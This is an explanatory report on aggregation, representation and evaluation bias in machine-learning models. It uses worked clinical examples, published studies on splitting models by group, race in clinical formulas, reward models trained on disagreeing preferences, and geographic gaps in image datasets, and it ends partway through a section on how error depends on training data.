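# Aggregation, representation and evaluation bias in AI models, and how diverse benchmarks detect them

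## The three biases and the terms used to test for them

In this report, an AI model is biased when it works systematically worse for some groups of people than for others. Three sources of this problem are aggregation bias and representation bias, which make a model work worse for a group, and evaluation bias, which keeps its makers from noticing. A model can have all three and still get a good average score, so testers look for them by trying the model on a varied set of people and reporting each group's results separately.

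Suppose a clinic wants to use a model to screen its patients for a disease. The model uses each patient's blood tests and medical record to flag who should have a full examination. The clinic first tests it on 1,000 past patients whose diagnoses are known. The model classifies 939 of them correctly, including 84 of the 100 who had the disease. It looks like a decent screening tool from these overall results, but it looks worse when they are split by age.

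| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cases the model finds | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Cases the model misses | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease whom the model flags | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Accuracy (share of patients classified correctly) | 95% | 89.5% | 93.9% |

The model misses 12 of the 20 older patients who are ill. These misses barely lower accuracy, even in the column for older patients, because most of those patients do not have the disease. A model that never flagged anyone over 65 would be right about 180 of the 200, or 90%, which is more accurate than this model, but it would miss all 20 patients who are ill.

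The pattern in the fictional clinic also occurs in real systems. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays. On 666 images from a Stanford dataset, it detected three conditions about as well as, or better than, board-certified radiologists, but its rate of missed disease varied much more between groups than theirs did. On a far larger dataset from Boston, it wrongly cleared women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more often than others, and Black women more often still. Younger patients had the higher error rate there, so it isn't safe to assume in advance which group a model will fail.

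### Where each bias enters

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from Harini Suresh and John Guttag, two computer scientists at MIT. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), they sorted the causes of harm into six kinds, according to the stage of a model's life cycle where each arises. Their revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), has seven.

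Developers typically start by deciding whom the model is for and collecting data on a sample of those people. For each person they record some features (the inputs, such as blood values) and a label (the right answer, such as whether the person had the disease). They then divide the sample. In Suresh and Guttag's loan-approval example, 600 of 1,000 records go to training, 100 to choosing between versions of the model, and 300 to a final test. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, usually on average over the whole training set. The developers then score the finished model on the records kept for the final test, and often on a benchmark, which is a fixed test set with a scoring rule that allows comparison between models. If the model outputs a risk between 0 and 1, someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags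 a patient. The model then goes into use, and the people it actually serves, called the use population, may not resemble the people in the sample.

Representation bias enters when developers collect training data with too few examples of some group for the model to work well on that group. In the clinic's case, the training records might have come mostly from working-age patients.

Aggregation bias arises during model building, when developers use one model, or one decision rule, for groups in which the same input should lead to different outputs, as when a blood value that is a warning sign at age 40 is ordinary at 80. The 2019 paper describes this as a difference between groups in the conditional distribution p(Y|X), the probability of a label Y given the inputs X. Because this probability is conditional on X, high blood values may be far more common among older patients without any aggregation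 bias, as long as a particular value carries the same risk at every age.

Evaluation bias occurs when a model is judged with data or metrics that do not reflect the people and conditions it will meet in use. If the clinic had tested its model only on patients under 65, it would have measured 95% accuracy and seen no problem. Suresh and Guttag changed their definition slightly between the two versions of their framework. In 2019 they counted an ill-suited metric as a source of evaluation bias in its own right, while in 2021 they defined the bias by unrepresentative benchmark data and said the choice of metric can make it worse. This report uses the broader 2019 definition, which is more useful to testers because the clinic's accuracy figures mislead even with older patients in the test set.

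Suresh and Guttag's other four sources are these:

- Historical bias: the data describe the world correctly, but a model that reproduces the world as it is or was does harm.
- Measurement bias: a recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest, or a poorer one for some groups, as when "has a diagnosis" stands in for "has the disease".
- Learning bias (the addition of 2021): choices about how to train the model, such as what quantity to optimise, widen the gaps between groups.
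- Deployment bias: people use the model for a different task, or in a different way, from the one its developers had in mind.

Both papers say these categories are not mutually exclusive, and a single model can have several of these biases at once. Other writers divide the categories differently. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) groups aggregation, learning and evaluation bias under "algorithmic bias". Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, use "algorithmic bias" only for the effects of model design, distinguish it from evaluation bias, and have no separate entry for aggregation bias. Readers therefore have to check what "algorithmic bias" covers in each paper.

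### The same symptom from different causes

Models that fail some group can need different fixes depending on the source of the failure, which Suresh and Guttag illustrate with a story about two colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model on past patients' records to detect heart attacks. It misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and she suspects that the records include too few women who had one. She adds more such records and retrains the model, and it improves for women. Her co-worker, who is hiring lab technicians, trains a model on people's ratings of candidates to predict from a résumé how suitable a candidate is. It judges women suitable much less often than men. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model's behaviour does not change.

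The researcher's heart-attack model showed representation bias because it lacked data on women. Her co-worker's hiring model had enough data but showed measurement bias. Its labels were human opinions of the candidates, used as a proxy for their real qualifications, and each new résumé came with another such opinion.

The framework expresses the same point as a chain of functions. First, *s* draws the sample from the population, and *r* and *t* turn the real quantities of interest into recorded features and labels, respectively. Training then produces the model *f*, and *k* computes its score on test data. Collecting data on more women changes only *s*. That was enough for the heart-attack model, but the hiring model's fault was in *t*. Aggregation bias is a limitation of *f*, and evaluation bias comes from *k* or the test data it uses.

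Real cases are likely to be messier than this thought experiment. (In the 2019 version, the researcher was an engineer with a smile detector, but the argument was the same.) Suresh and Guttag mention that diagnoses differ in accuracy between men and women for conditions in which doctors have to assess pain. So a real heart-attack model could easily have too few women in its records and also have some women's heart attacks recorded as something else. More data would help with the shortage but would not correct the wrong labels.

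The clinic's 12 missed cases could have several causes. The training data may have included too few older patients. It may have included plenty, but a single rule may not suit both age groups. Or doctors may have missed the disease in older people for years, and the model learned from their records. Any of these could produce the same row in the table, but they require very different remedies.

### Two confusions over names

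Representation bias is easy to confuse with representational harm, especially as some writers call it "representational bias". The bias is a shortage of data, which can cause harm. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) tie representational harm to three behaviours of language systems: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, and erasing it, for instance by denying that it exists. They define the harm itself as the effect of these behaviours on the world, namely the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. Suresh and Guttag contrast representational harm with allocative harm, in which people lose opportunities or resources.

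Either can occur without the other. The clinic's older patients may lose treatment because of a shortage of data, but nobody has stereotyped them. Conversely, Suresh and Guttag describe word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) in which "nurse" lies close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. They class this as historical bias because the embeddings reproduce a stereotype found in the text they came from.

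Tantalaki and colleagues surveyed how people connect biases with harms. They gave 251 students, with ChatGPT as an extra respondent, short scenarios about biased systems and asked which harms would follow. For a diagnostic system with representation bias, 60% expected damage to the patient's health and 53% expected a lost opportunity. For the patient's social group, 67% expected stereotyping. The same share expected stereotyping from algorithmic bias, and 79% expected it from measurement bias. These figures are rough because each scenario got only about 16 answers, and they reflect what people expect in invented cases. Still, they don't support the idea that representational harm is especially tied to representation bias.

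"Aggregation bias" has a second meaning. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) define it in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* as drawing false conclusions about individuals from observations of a whole population, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy. They count Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses within the groups, as one type of it. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Within departments, women did as well as men or slightly better, but they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

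The mistake in the Berkeley case is in how people read the pooled figures, and no predictive model is involved. Aggregation bias in Suresh and Guttag's sense is instead a fault in a model, which would remain even if everyone read the statistics correctly. The two are easy to confuse because Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate their definition with Suresh and Guttag's own example, diabetes patients in whom the blood marker HbA1c differs by sex and ethnicity. The confusion continues in later papers. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives both meanings in consecutive sentences, and *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias* (2024) pairs Mehrabi's aggregation bias with Suresh and Guttag's representation bias. From here on, aggregation bias means the fault in the model.

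### The basic measures

A tester needs a few numbers to find any of these biases, and a medical example shows how they work. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the benign ones.

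Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model finds. For ADNEX it is 414 out of 434, or 95%, and the other 20 are misses, or false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the model wrongly flags, here 164 out of 460, or 36%. (Medical papers often give specificity instead, which is 100% minus this rate.) The two rates are best read together, because lowering the threshold can raise both but never reduces either. A false positive rate of 36% is less bad than it sounds, because a 10% threshold implies a judgement that up to nine unnecessary major operations are acceptable for one woman with cancer to get the operation she needs.

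Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should turn out to have the disease. The number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the number expected from adding up ADNEX's predicted risks, so the model underestimated risk in these women. It still ranked them well. Given one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, it assigned the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour 91% of the time. Because a model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, a tester has to check both.

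Each of these numbers can be an aggregate score, averaged over everyone in the test set, or a score for one group. Disaggregated evaluation is the practice of reporting results for each group separately. In the clinic's table, the aggregate sensitivity is 84%, but sensitivity is 95% for younger patients and 40% for older ones. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the extreme case in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. If 90 people in a test set belong to group A and 10 to group B, a system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B has an accuracy of 90%. They also note that the practice is not unique to AI, since the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age.

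Splitting results by group does not always reveal a gap, and results for small groups can be inconclusive. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with the first human reader of each scan and found no notable differences across groups by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, however, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the human reader's. Few of those women had cancer, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 16 points lower to no difference.

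## Aggregation bias: one model for groups that differ

Aggregation bias arises when a single model is applied to groups for which the same inputs should lead to different outputs. The probability of the outcome given the inputs, p(Y|X), differs between the groups, but the model either cannot tell the groups apart or is too simple to account for the difference.

Suppose the clinic's patients belong to two groups, A and B. Among patients with a middling value of some blood marker, 20% of group A and 70% of group B have the disease. The model receives the marker but not the group, so it has to give all these patients the same answer. If the groups are equally large, 45% of these patients have the disease, so "no disease" is right more often than "disease". A model that also receives the group can give each group its own answer.

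| | Answer | Errors in A | Errors in B | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, equal groups (pooled risk 45%) | "No disease" for everyone | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| One model, B is 90% of the data (pooled risk 65%) | "Disease" for everyone | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| Model with the group as an input, equal groups | "No disease" for A, "disease" for B | 20% | 30% | 25% |

The single answer changes once B makes up more than 60% of the data, because the pooled risk then exceeds 50%. Below 60%, group B gets the worse result even when it is the slightly larger group, so aggregation bias can harm a majority.

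More data of the same kind would not change this. A million extra records would make the 45% estimate more precise, but it would still be too high for group A and too low for group B. Adding records from B alone would push the mix past 60% and shift the harm to A. Testers can distinguish aggregation bias from representation bias because the two respond differently to extra data.

The example assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A screening clinic would consider a miss worse, so it might flag everyone with a risk above 30%. The single model would then flag all patients with this marker value, including those in group A, 80% of whom are healthy, while a model with the group as an input would flag only those in group B.

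If p(Y|X) is the same in every group, aggregation bias does not arise, because the best prediction for a given marker value is the same for everyone. The best single model is then also the best model for each group. This assumes the model is flexible enough to follow the true relationship. A straight line fitted to a curve fits best where most of the data lie, and it predicts poorly for a group at the other end of the curve.

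### Blood sugar and tweets

Suresh and Guttag (2019) use diabetes as an example of aggregation bias. Doctors widely use HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, to diagnose and monitor the disease. Suresh and Guttag note that this marker differs by sex and ethnicity, and they cite work showing that the complications of diabetes also differ between ethnic groups. They conclude that a single model for predicting complications is unlikely to be the best one for any group, even if the training data represent all groups equally. This is a good reason to expect aggregation bias, but they did not test such a model or measure how much accuracy it would lose.

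In the 2021 version, Suresh and Guttag use an example from social media instead. Patton and colleagues (2020) studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago and hired people from the community to interpret them. These experts found mistakes that general language tools would make. Some emojis and hashtags had local meanings, and some phrases that would sound aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. Here X is the text of a tweet and Y is whether it is a threat, and the same text calls for different labels depending on who wrote it. (AI graders can have a similar fault, when their scores depend on the language of an answer.)

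The tweets are a less clear example of aggregation bias than HbA1c. A general tool may do badly on them because its training data included few such tweets, which is representation bias, or because outsiders labelled them wrongly, which is measurement bias. Suresh and Guttag also cite the Chicago project's way of labelling as a remedy for measurement bias. Aggregation bias is only the part of the problem that would remain if the tool were trained on plenty of correctly labelled tweets.

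### Why withholding the group does not help

Developers sometimes leave sex, age or ethnicity out of a model's inputs so that it treats everyone alike. Suresh and Guttag point out that this does not address aggregation bias. In the worked example, the single model that is wrong for 70% of group B does not have group membership as an input.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, worked out how much such a "group-blind" model can lose. They judge each option by the group for which it works worst, and they define the benefit of splitting as a difference:

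benefit = (worst-group loss of the best group-blind model) − (worst-group loss of the best separate models)

One measure of loss is the average distance between a model's output and the true risk. For the clinic's patients with the middling marker value, the best single output is 45%, which is 25 points off for both groups. Separate outputs of 20% and 70% match the true risks, so the benefit of splitting is 25 points.

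Wang and colleagues also proved that this benefit is at most the average disagreement between the two best separate models. It is at least half that disagreement minus two terms, one measuring how differently the inputs are distributed in the two groups and one for the separate models' own errors. In the clinic example, the disagreement is 50 points. Both subtracted terms are zero because every patient has the same marker value and the separate models predict the risks exactly, so the lower limit is 25 points, which equals the actual benefit.

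Group-blind models do worst when groups have similar inputs but those inputs predict different outcomes in each group. Wang and colleagues show that neither more data nor a different type of model can remove the loss in such cases, because the model lacks the information to distinguish the groups.

A group-blind model may do fine when the groups' inputs look very different. Suppose one group's marker values cluster tightly around 10 and everyone above 10 is ill, while the other group's cluster around 50 and everyone below 50 is ill. A model with a single cut-off will get about half of at least one group wrong. A model that can flag a range, from 10 to 50, will be nearly right about both, because the marker value indicates the group. Wang and colleagues use a similar constructed case. Leaving the group out of the inputs therefore does less damage to a flexible model with many inputs that correlate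 with the group, though such a model is hardly blind to the group.

### Separate and partly shared models

Giving the model each person's group as an input can fail to fix aggregation bias if the model is too simple. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example with two groups and one informative feature. In the majority group, people with a positive value always have the outcome and people with a negative value never do. In the minority group, the reverse is true. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the sum is high enough. Adding the group as an input raises or lowers the sum for everyone in a group, but the feature still has a single weight, and the two groups need opposite ones. As a result, no linear classifier can be right more than half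 the time about both groups at once.

They call this loss of accuracy the cost of coupling. They proved that it is at least 25 percentage points on the least favourable data, for both linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size.

Their remedy is to train a separate, or "decoupled", classifier for each group:

1. Divide the training data by group.
2. For each group, train several candidate classifiers that flag different numbers of people.
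3. Try every combination of one candidate per group, and keep the one with the lowest joint loss. This is a formula in which the developers state how much accuracy they would give up for some fairness goal, such as flagging equal shares of each group.

The drawback is that each classifier learns only from its own group. If 200 of the clinic's 1,000 training records come from patients over 65, the model for those patients learns from 200 records. A shared model would also use the other 800 to learn patterns that hold at every age, such as which combinations of blood values are dangerous.

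Dwork and colleagues therefore also describe a compromise, in which the model for one group is trained on the other groups' records too, but with a lower weight, between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0 the models are fully separate, and at 1 the records of all groups count equally. With a weight of 0.1, the clinic's 800 younger patients would count as much as 80 older patients in training the model for older patients. Developers can find a good weight by testing several on records held back from training.

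The theory gives a rough estimate of how many records a group needs before the other groups' data stop being useful. This number depends on how much the advantage of one classifier over another differs between groups. If this difference is halved, a group needs about four times as many records. Small groups that resemble the rest gain the most from sharing data, and large, distinctive groups can do without it.

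Experiments by Dwork and colleagues are consistent with this. They ran the method with linear regression on more than 40 public datasets, and it reduced the loss on many of them and increased it on far fewer. But separate models trained only on their own group's records did clearly worse on a number of datasets than one model with the group as an input. The datasets had no suitable sensitive attributes, so the researchers defined the groups by the first yes-or-no feature with at least 100 examples of each value. The results therefore concern splitting in general and don't show how often it helps real demographic groups.

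A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that a shared model can judge a minority by the majority's features. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise people in suits, using 462 pictures of men in suits and 44 of women. The ten women that the shared classifier ranked highest included one in a tuxedo, which is more typical of the men. Adding gender as an input did not change the top ten, but training separate classifiers for men and women changed two of the pictures. The shared and separate classifiers were both 94.5% accurate overall, and the researchers present the result only as an anecdote.

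Groups can also share part of the model rather than part of the data. Suresh and Guttag mention multitask learning, in which groups have some parameters in common and others of their own. They also mention transforming the inputs until p(Y|X) is the same in every group, so that one model is enough. However, Dwork and colleagues note that in some jurisdictions it is illegal to use different classifiers, or even different weights, for protected groups in tasks such as hiring.

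### When splitting does harm

Wang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, separate models are never worse than a group-blind one. With limited data they can be worse, because a model trained on few records may fit chance patterns in those records. The uncertainty in their result depends on the size of the smaller group and the model's complexity. They also compared the two approaches on 40 public datasets. Splitting helped little wherever the separate models nearly agreed with each other. The theory guaranteed a large benefit in only two datasets, and both showed one. Each group had at least 8,000 records, so the experiment does not cover the small groups for which splitting is riskiest.

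Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two conditions for using a separate model for each group. Each model should be at least as accurate for its group as a pooled model that ignores groups (rationality) and as any other group's model (envy-freeness). Members of a group would otherwise get more accurate predictions by hiding their membership, if the first condition fails, or by claiming to belong to another group, if the second does.

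These conditions differ from requiring equal accuracy. In one of their constructed examples, the best separate classifiers err on 33% of each of two groups. The groups need opposite answers and one is slightly larger (604 people against 600), so a pooled classifier adopts the larger group's rule and errs on 67% of the smaller group. Forcing the pooled classifier to be equally accurate for both groups results in a 50% error rate for each, so both would prefer the separate classifiers.

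To meet the two conditions, Ustun and colleagues start with the pooled model and split it one attribute at a time, for instance first by sex and then only the men by age. They test the candidates on held-back data and discard those that break a condition. They report that this improved accuracy on real datasets without breaking either condition on the test data. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) builds on a similar condition and learns the groups together with their models, for cases without recorded demographic data.

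Adding group attributes to a single model can make it worse for some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, both with and without sex and age group among its inputs.

| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
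| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The added inputs lowered the error rate overall, and by a lot for young women, but raised it for young men and older women. These errors were measured on the training data, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same kind of effect on test data.

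They illustrate one cause with a constructed example. Suppose that young men and older women have a disease, while older men and young women do not. A simple model adds one fixed amount to the risk score for being young and another for being female. It can flag young men only if the amount for being young lifts the score over the threshold by itself, and older women only if the amount for being female does. Young women receive both amounts, so a model that flags the other two groups wrongly flags all young women too. A model without sex or age would have predicted that no one had the disease. It would have made more errors overall (50 instead of 24, among 101 people), but none on young women.

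This happens often in practice. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the standard set-up, a logistic regression with one such fixed amount per attribute, on six clinical datasets. At least one group had a statistically significant violation of rationality or envy-freeness on four of the datasets when measured by error rate, and on five when measured by calibration. Fully separate models removed every violation on one heart dataset but raised errors for HIV-positive patients over 30 on another. No technique was best in every case, and they conclude that the most reliable protection is to check each group. If a model does worse than the generic model for a group, developers can give that group the generic model's predictions instead.

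*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about models that predict how much a treatment or an advertisement will change each person's outcome. Averaging these predictions over a group may not give the group's true average effect. Adding group indicators, training separate models or collecting more data does not necessarily fix this. One reason, which also applies to ordinary prediction, is that many training methods penalise complexity, and the penalty can remove the group indicator from the finished model.

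### Race in clinical formulas

The use of group attributes is most contentious in medicine, where many formulas include the patient's race. A well-known example is the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, which estimates kidney function from a blood test. It multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, so an estimate of 18 became almost 21. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the adjustment could prevent a Black patient from doing so. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race.

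Removing race from a model can also do harm. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, 2023) used data on 4,230 patients to build four models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return after surgery. Including race and ethnicity improved the predictions for minority patients and made them fairer on several measures. The researchers warn that simply omitting race and ethnicity may lead to inappropriate care for these patients.

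Groups can differ for reasons unrelated to biology, such as data quality. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a model of colorectal cancer risk that relies on family history. The quality of the family-history data varied by race. Adjusting for race improved the predictions and increased the proportion of Black participants in the high-risk group.

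Suppose that in each of two groups, 20% of people have a family history of a cancer. Their risk of the cancer is 10%, and everyone else's is 2%. The first group's records are complete, so people with no recorded history have a risk of 2%. In the second group, doctors have recorded only half of the family histories, so the people with no recorded history include some who have one. The average risk among them is 2.9%. The disease behaves identically in both groups, but p(Y|X) differs because X is what the records contain. A model that ignores the group will underestimate the risk for patients in the second group with no recorded history. Better records would remove the need to adjust for group, but until someone collects them, the adjustment helps the group with the worse data.

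However, Suriyakumar and colleagues checked a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Using sex and race lowered the model's overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose recorded race was neither Black nor white. Both increases were statistically significant. Predictions for men in the latter group would have been 5.6 points more accurate if they had reported any other race.

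Using race in a formula can also be objectionable even when it improves predictions, because race may be standing in for social conditions such as poverty or poor access to care. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that including race in the formula then makes the difference look like the result of something unchangeable, which gives people a reason not to address its causes.

These findings come from different models and different data, so they conflict less than they seem to. Including race can improve one formula and make another worse, so the evidence doesn't support always including it or always removing it. Suriyakumar and colleagues would include race only where there is evidence of a gain, which seems the right default for accuracy. They would still collect it for testing, because a clinic that does not record race cannot find out whether its model fails patients of one race. Error rates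 can't settle whether an accurate adjustment is acceptable when it reflects social disadvantage.

### Reward models and people who disagree

The same fault occurs in the training of AI assistants. Developers often show people two answers to a question and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. In the notation above, X is the question with its two answers and Y is the person's choice. The reward model usually receives no information about the person. If people disagree, p(Y|X) differs between them, but a single model is fitted to all their choices.

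Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one. The usual formula makes the probability of choosing one answer over another depend only on the difference between their scores, and a 60% preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.4. That difference would be the same whether everyone slightly preferred short answers or 60% firmly wanted short answers and 40% firmly wanted long ones. An assistant that maximises the score will give everyone short answers, which hardly anyone minds in the first case but which fails 40% of users in the second.

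*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs. It proves that ordinary preference learning combines conflicting choices according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

The Borda count can rank one answer first even when a majority prefers another. For example, 60% of people might rank three answers A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If people compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, which averages 70%. The reward model will therefore give B the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If C were not an option, A would score highest.

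Their alternative is to have the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range indicates that people disagree. They tried this on a public dataset in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict. Using the ranges to avoid answers that some people would score very low also made the reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a system's safety training.

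Developers could also train separate reward models for different groups of people, but each would learn from fewer comparisons, the same drawback that separate models have in the clinic. Each of the clinic's patients either has the disease or doesn't, so a model that is given the patient's group can be more accurate for everyone. An assistant can likewise adapt the length of its answers to each user. But some rules, such as which dangerous requests to refuse, have to be the same for all users, and knowing who disagrees with whom doesn't settle what those rules should be. Someone has to decide how much weight each group's preferences get, and developers who pool the comparisons have made that decision by default.

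## Representation bias: too few training examples from a group

Representation bias, unlike aggregation bias, should shrink when developers add training examples from the underrepresented group. A model can work as well for a group with few examples as for everyone else, so a low count alone doesn't establish the bias. Researchers have therefore studied when a low count makes a model work less well for a group.

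### How a group ends up short of data

Suresh and Guttag describe three ways representation bias can arise. The first is choosing the wrong target population, the people the data are supposed to describe. For example, patient records from Boston may poorly represent patients in Indianapolis, or even patients in Boston 30 years later.

A group can also have too few training examples even when the sample matches the target population. Suppose that population is adults aged 18 to 40, of whom 5% are pregnant. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 50 pregnant people. Even if the model is used on exactly this population, it has only about 50 examples from which to learn what is different about pregnancy.

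The third cause of representation bias is uneven sampling. Hospitals may have data on an infectious disease only for patients who seemed ill enough to need further tests. Suresh and Guttag note that older and poorer people are less likely to own a smartphone, so datasets collected through smartphone apps can miss them.

Developers who match their training data to the use population remove the first and third causes of representation bias, but not the second. If a group is a small minority, they may have to collect more examples from it than its share of the population would give.

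### ImageNet and its successors

The usual example of representation bias is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare image classifiers. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and accompanying text to estimate where its images came from. Of the images they could place, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, although China and India together have more than a third of the world's people. In a second collection, Open Images, six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. These shares are rough because the researchers could place only about 2 million of the 9 million Open Images photos and a smaller proportion of ImageNet's.

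They then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images of various kinds of people from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet was much less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these images than those in ImageNet's own test set, and it often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. A classifier trained on Open Images also did worse on the Hyderabad images. On photos from several countries, its confidence was consistently high for bridegrooms from the United States but erratic for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. For some other labels, its results were similar across countries.

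The researchers used web search and an image classifier to find these photos. This may have excluded the pictures that classifiers most often mislabel, so the real gaps could be larger. The researchers also did not vary the training data, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the shortage of training examples contributed to the gaps.

Suresh and Guttag treat ImageNet as a case of uneven sampling, because its target population was meant to be "all natural images". Shankar and colleagues stress that its creators built it for specific purposes and that problems may start when others adopt it for new ones, which is closer to having a target population that doesn't fit the new use.

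Newer collections are far larger but still skewed. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three sets of images with English captions that developers commonly use to train image models. They used a language model to find place names in the captions and match them to countries, for 20 common subjects such as houses, roads and flags. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that gave a location, compared with 3.8% for African countries and 1.8% for South American countries. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly with its population. More than half of the captions gave no location, so the true shares could differ.

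Representation depends on the variety of images as well as their number. Basu and colleagues found that Norway had more images than Mexico in one of the collections, but they were less varied and mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. A model trained on that collection could therefore learn little about Norwegian kitchens, despite the number of images from Norway.

### Geographic gaps in newer models

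Models trained on these larger collections are also less accurate for some regions than others. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 image models on photos of household objects. On Dollar Street, a test set covering homes in 54 countries, the best CLIP model, which learns from images paired with text, was 17 percentage points less accurate for African homes than for European ones. As models' ImageNet scores rose, their accuracy on Dollar Street improved almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, so the gap widened. On a second test set, GeoDE, the same CLIP model had a gap of 6.5 points, but better ImageNet scores did not reliably reduce the gaps there either.

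Retraining the last layer of one model on part of Dollar Street reduced the gap between regions from 17.1 to 5.5 points on the rest of Dollar Street, and from 4.9 to 1.6 points on GeoDE. The GeoDE result is the stronger evidence that more representative data helped, because the retraining used no GeoDE photos.

Later results are mixed:

- *More capable models.* *DINOv3* (2025) presents a general-purpose image model that scored 23% lower on the poorest households than on the richest. Its relative gap between Europe and Africa was over 14%, compared with over 17% for its predecessor. *STAMP* (2026) reports that, across a range of image models, the better ones gained more accuracy on higher-income households.
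- *More data.* Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared models trained on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion different pairs of images and text. They conclude that more data reduces disparities. On GeoDE the regional gap did shrink, by less than a point. On Dollar Street the income gap narrowed only for the smallest of their three models, and for the largest it stayed at about 32 points.
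- *Video generation.* *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) found no large regional differences in how well generated videos of tourist attractions matched human judgements. However, it treated differences of less than one point as negligible, and Africa had only eight attractions in the test. Their average score was 3.0, against 3.6 for the Americas, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate gap.

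Comparing accuracy between regions can't separate the effect of scarce training data from other causes. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), which tested how well models guess where a photo was taken, links low accuracy to both scarce training data and ambiguous scenery. To isolate the effect of scarcity, researchers have to change the training data.

### A model of how error depends on the data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error a model makes on a group g:

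error in group g = σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups.

- The first term, σ² n_g^(−p), is error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The number σ sets its size, and p sets how fast it shrinks.
- The second term, τ² n^(−q), is error that examples from any group can reduce, with τ and q in the same roles.
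- The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

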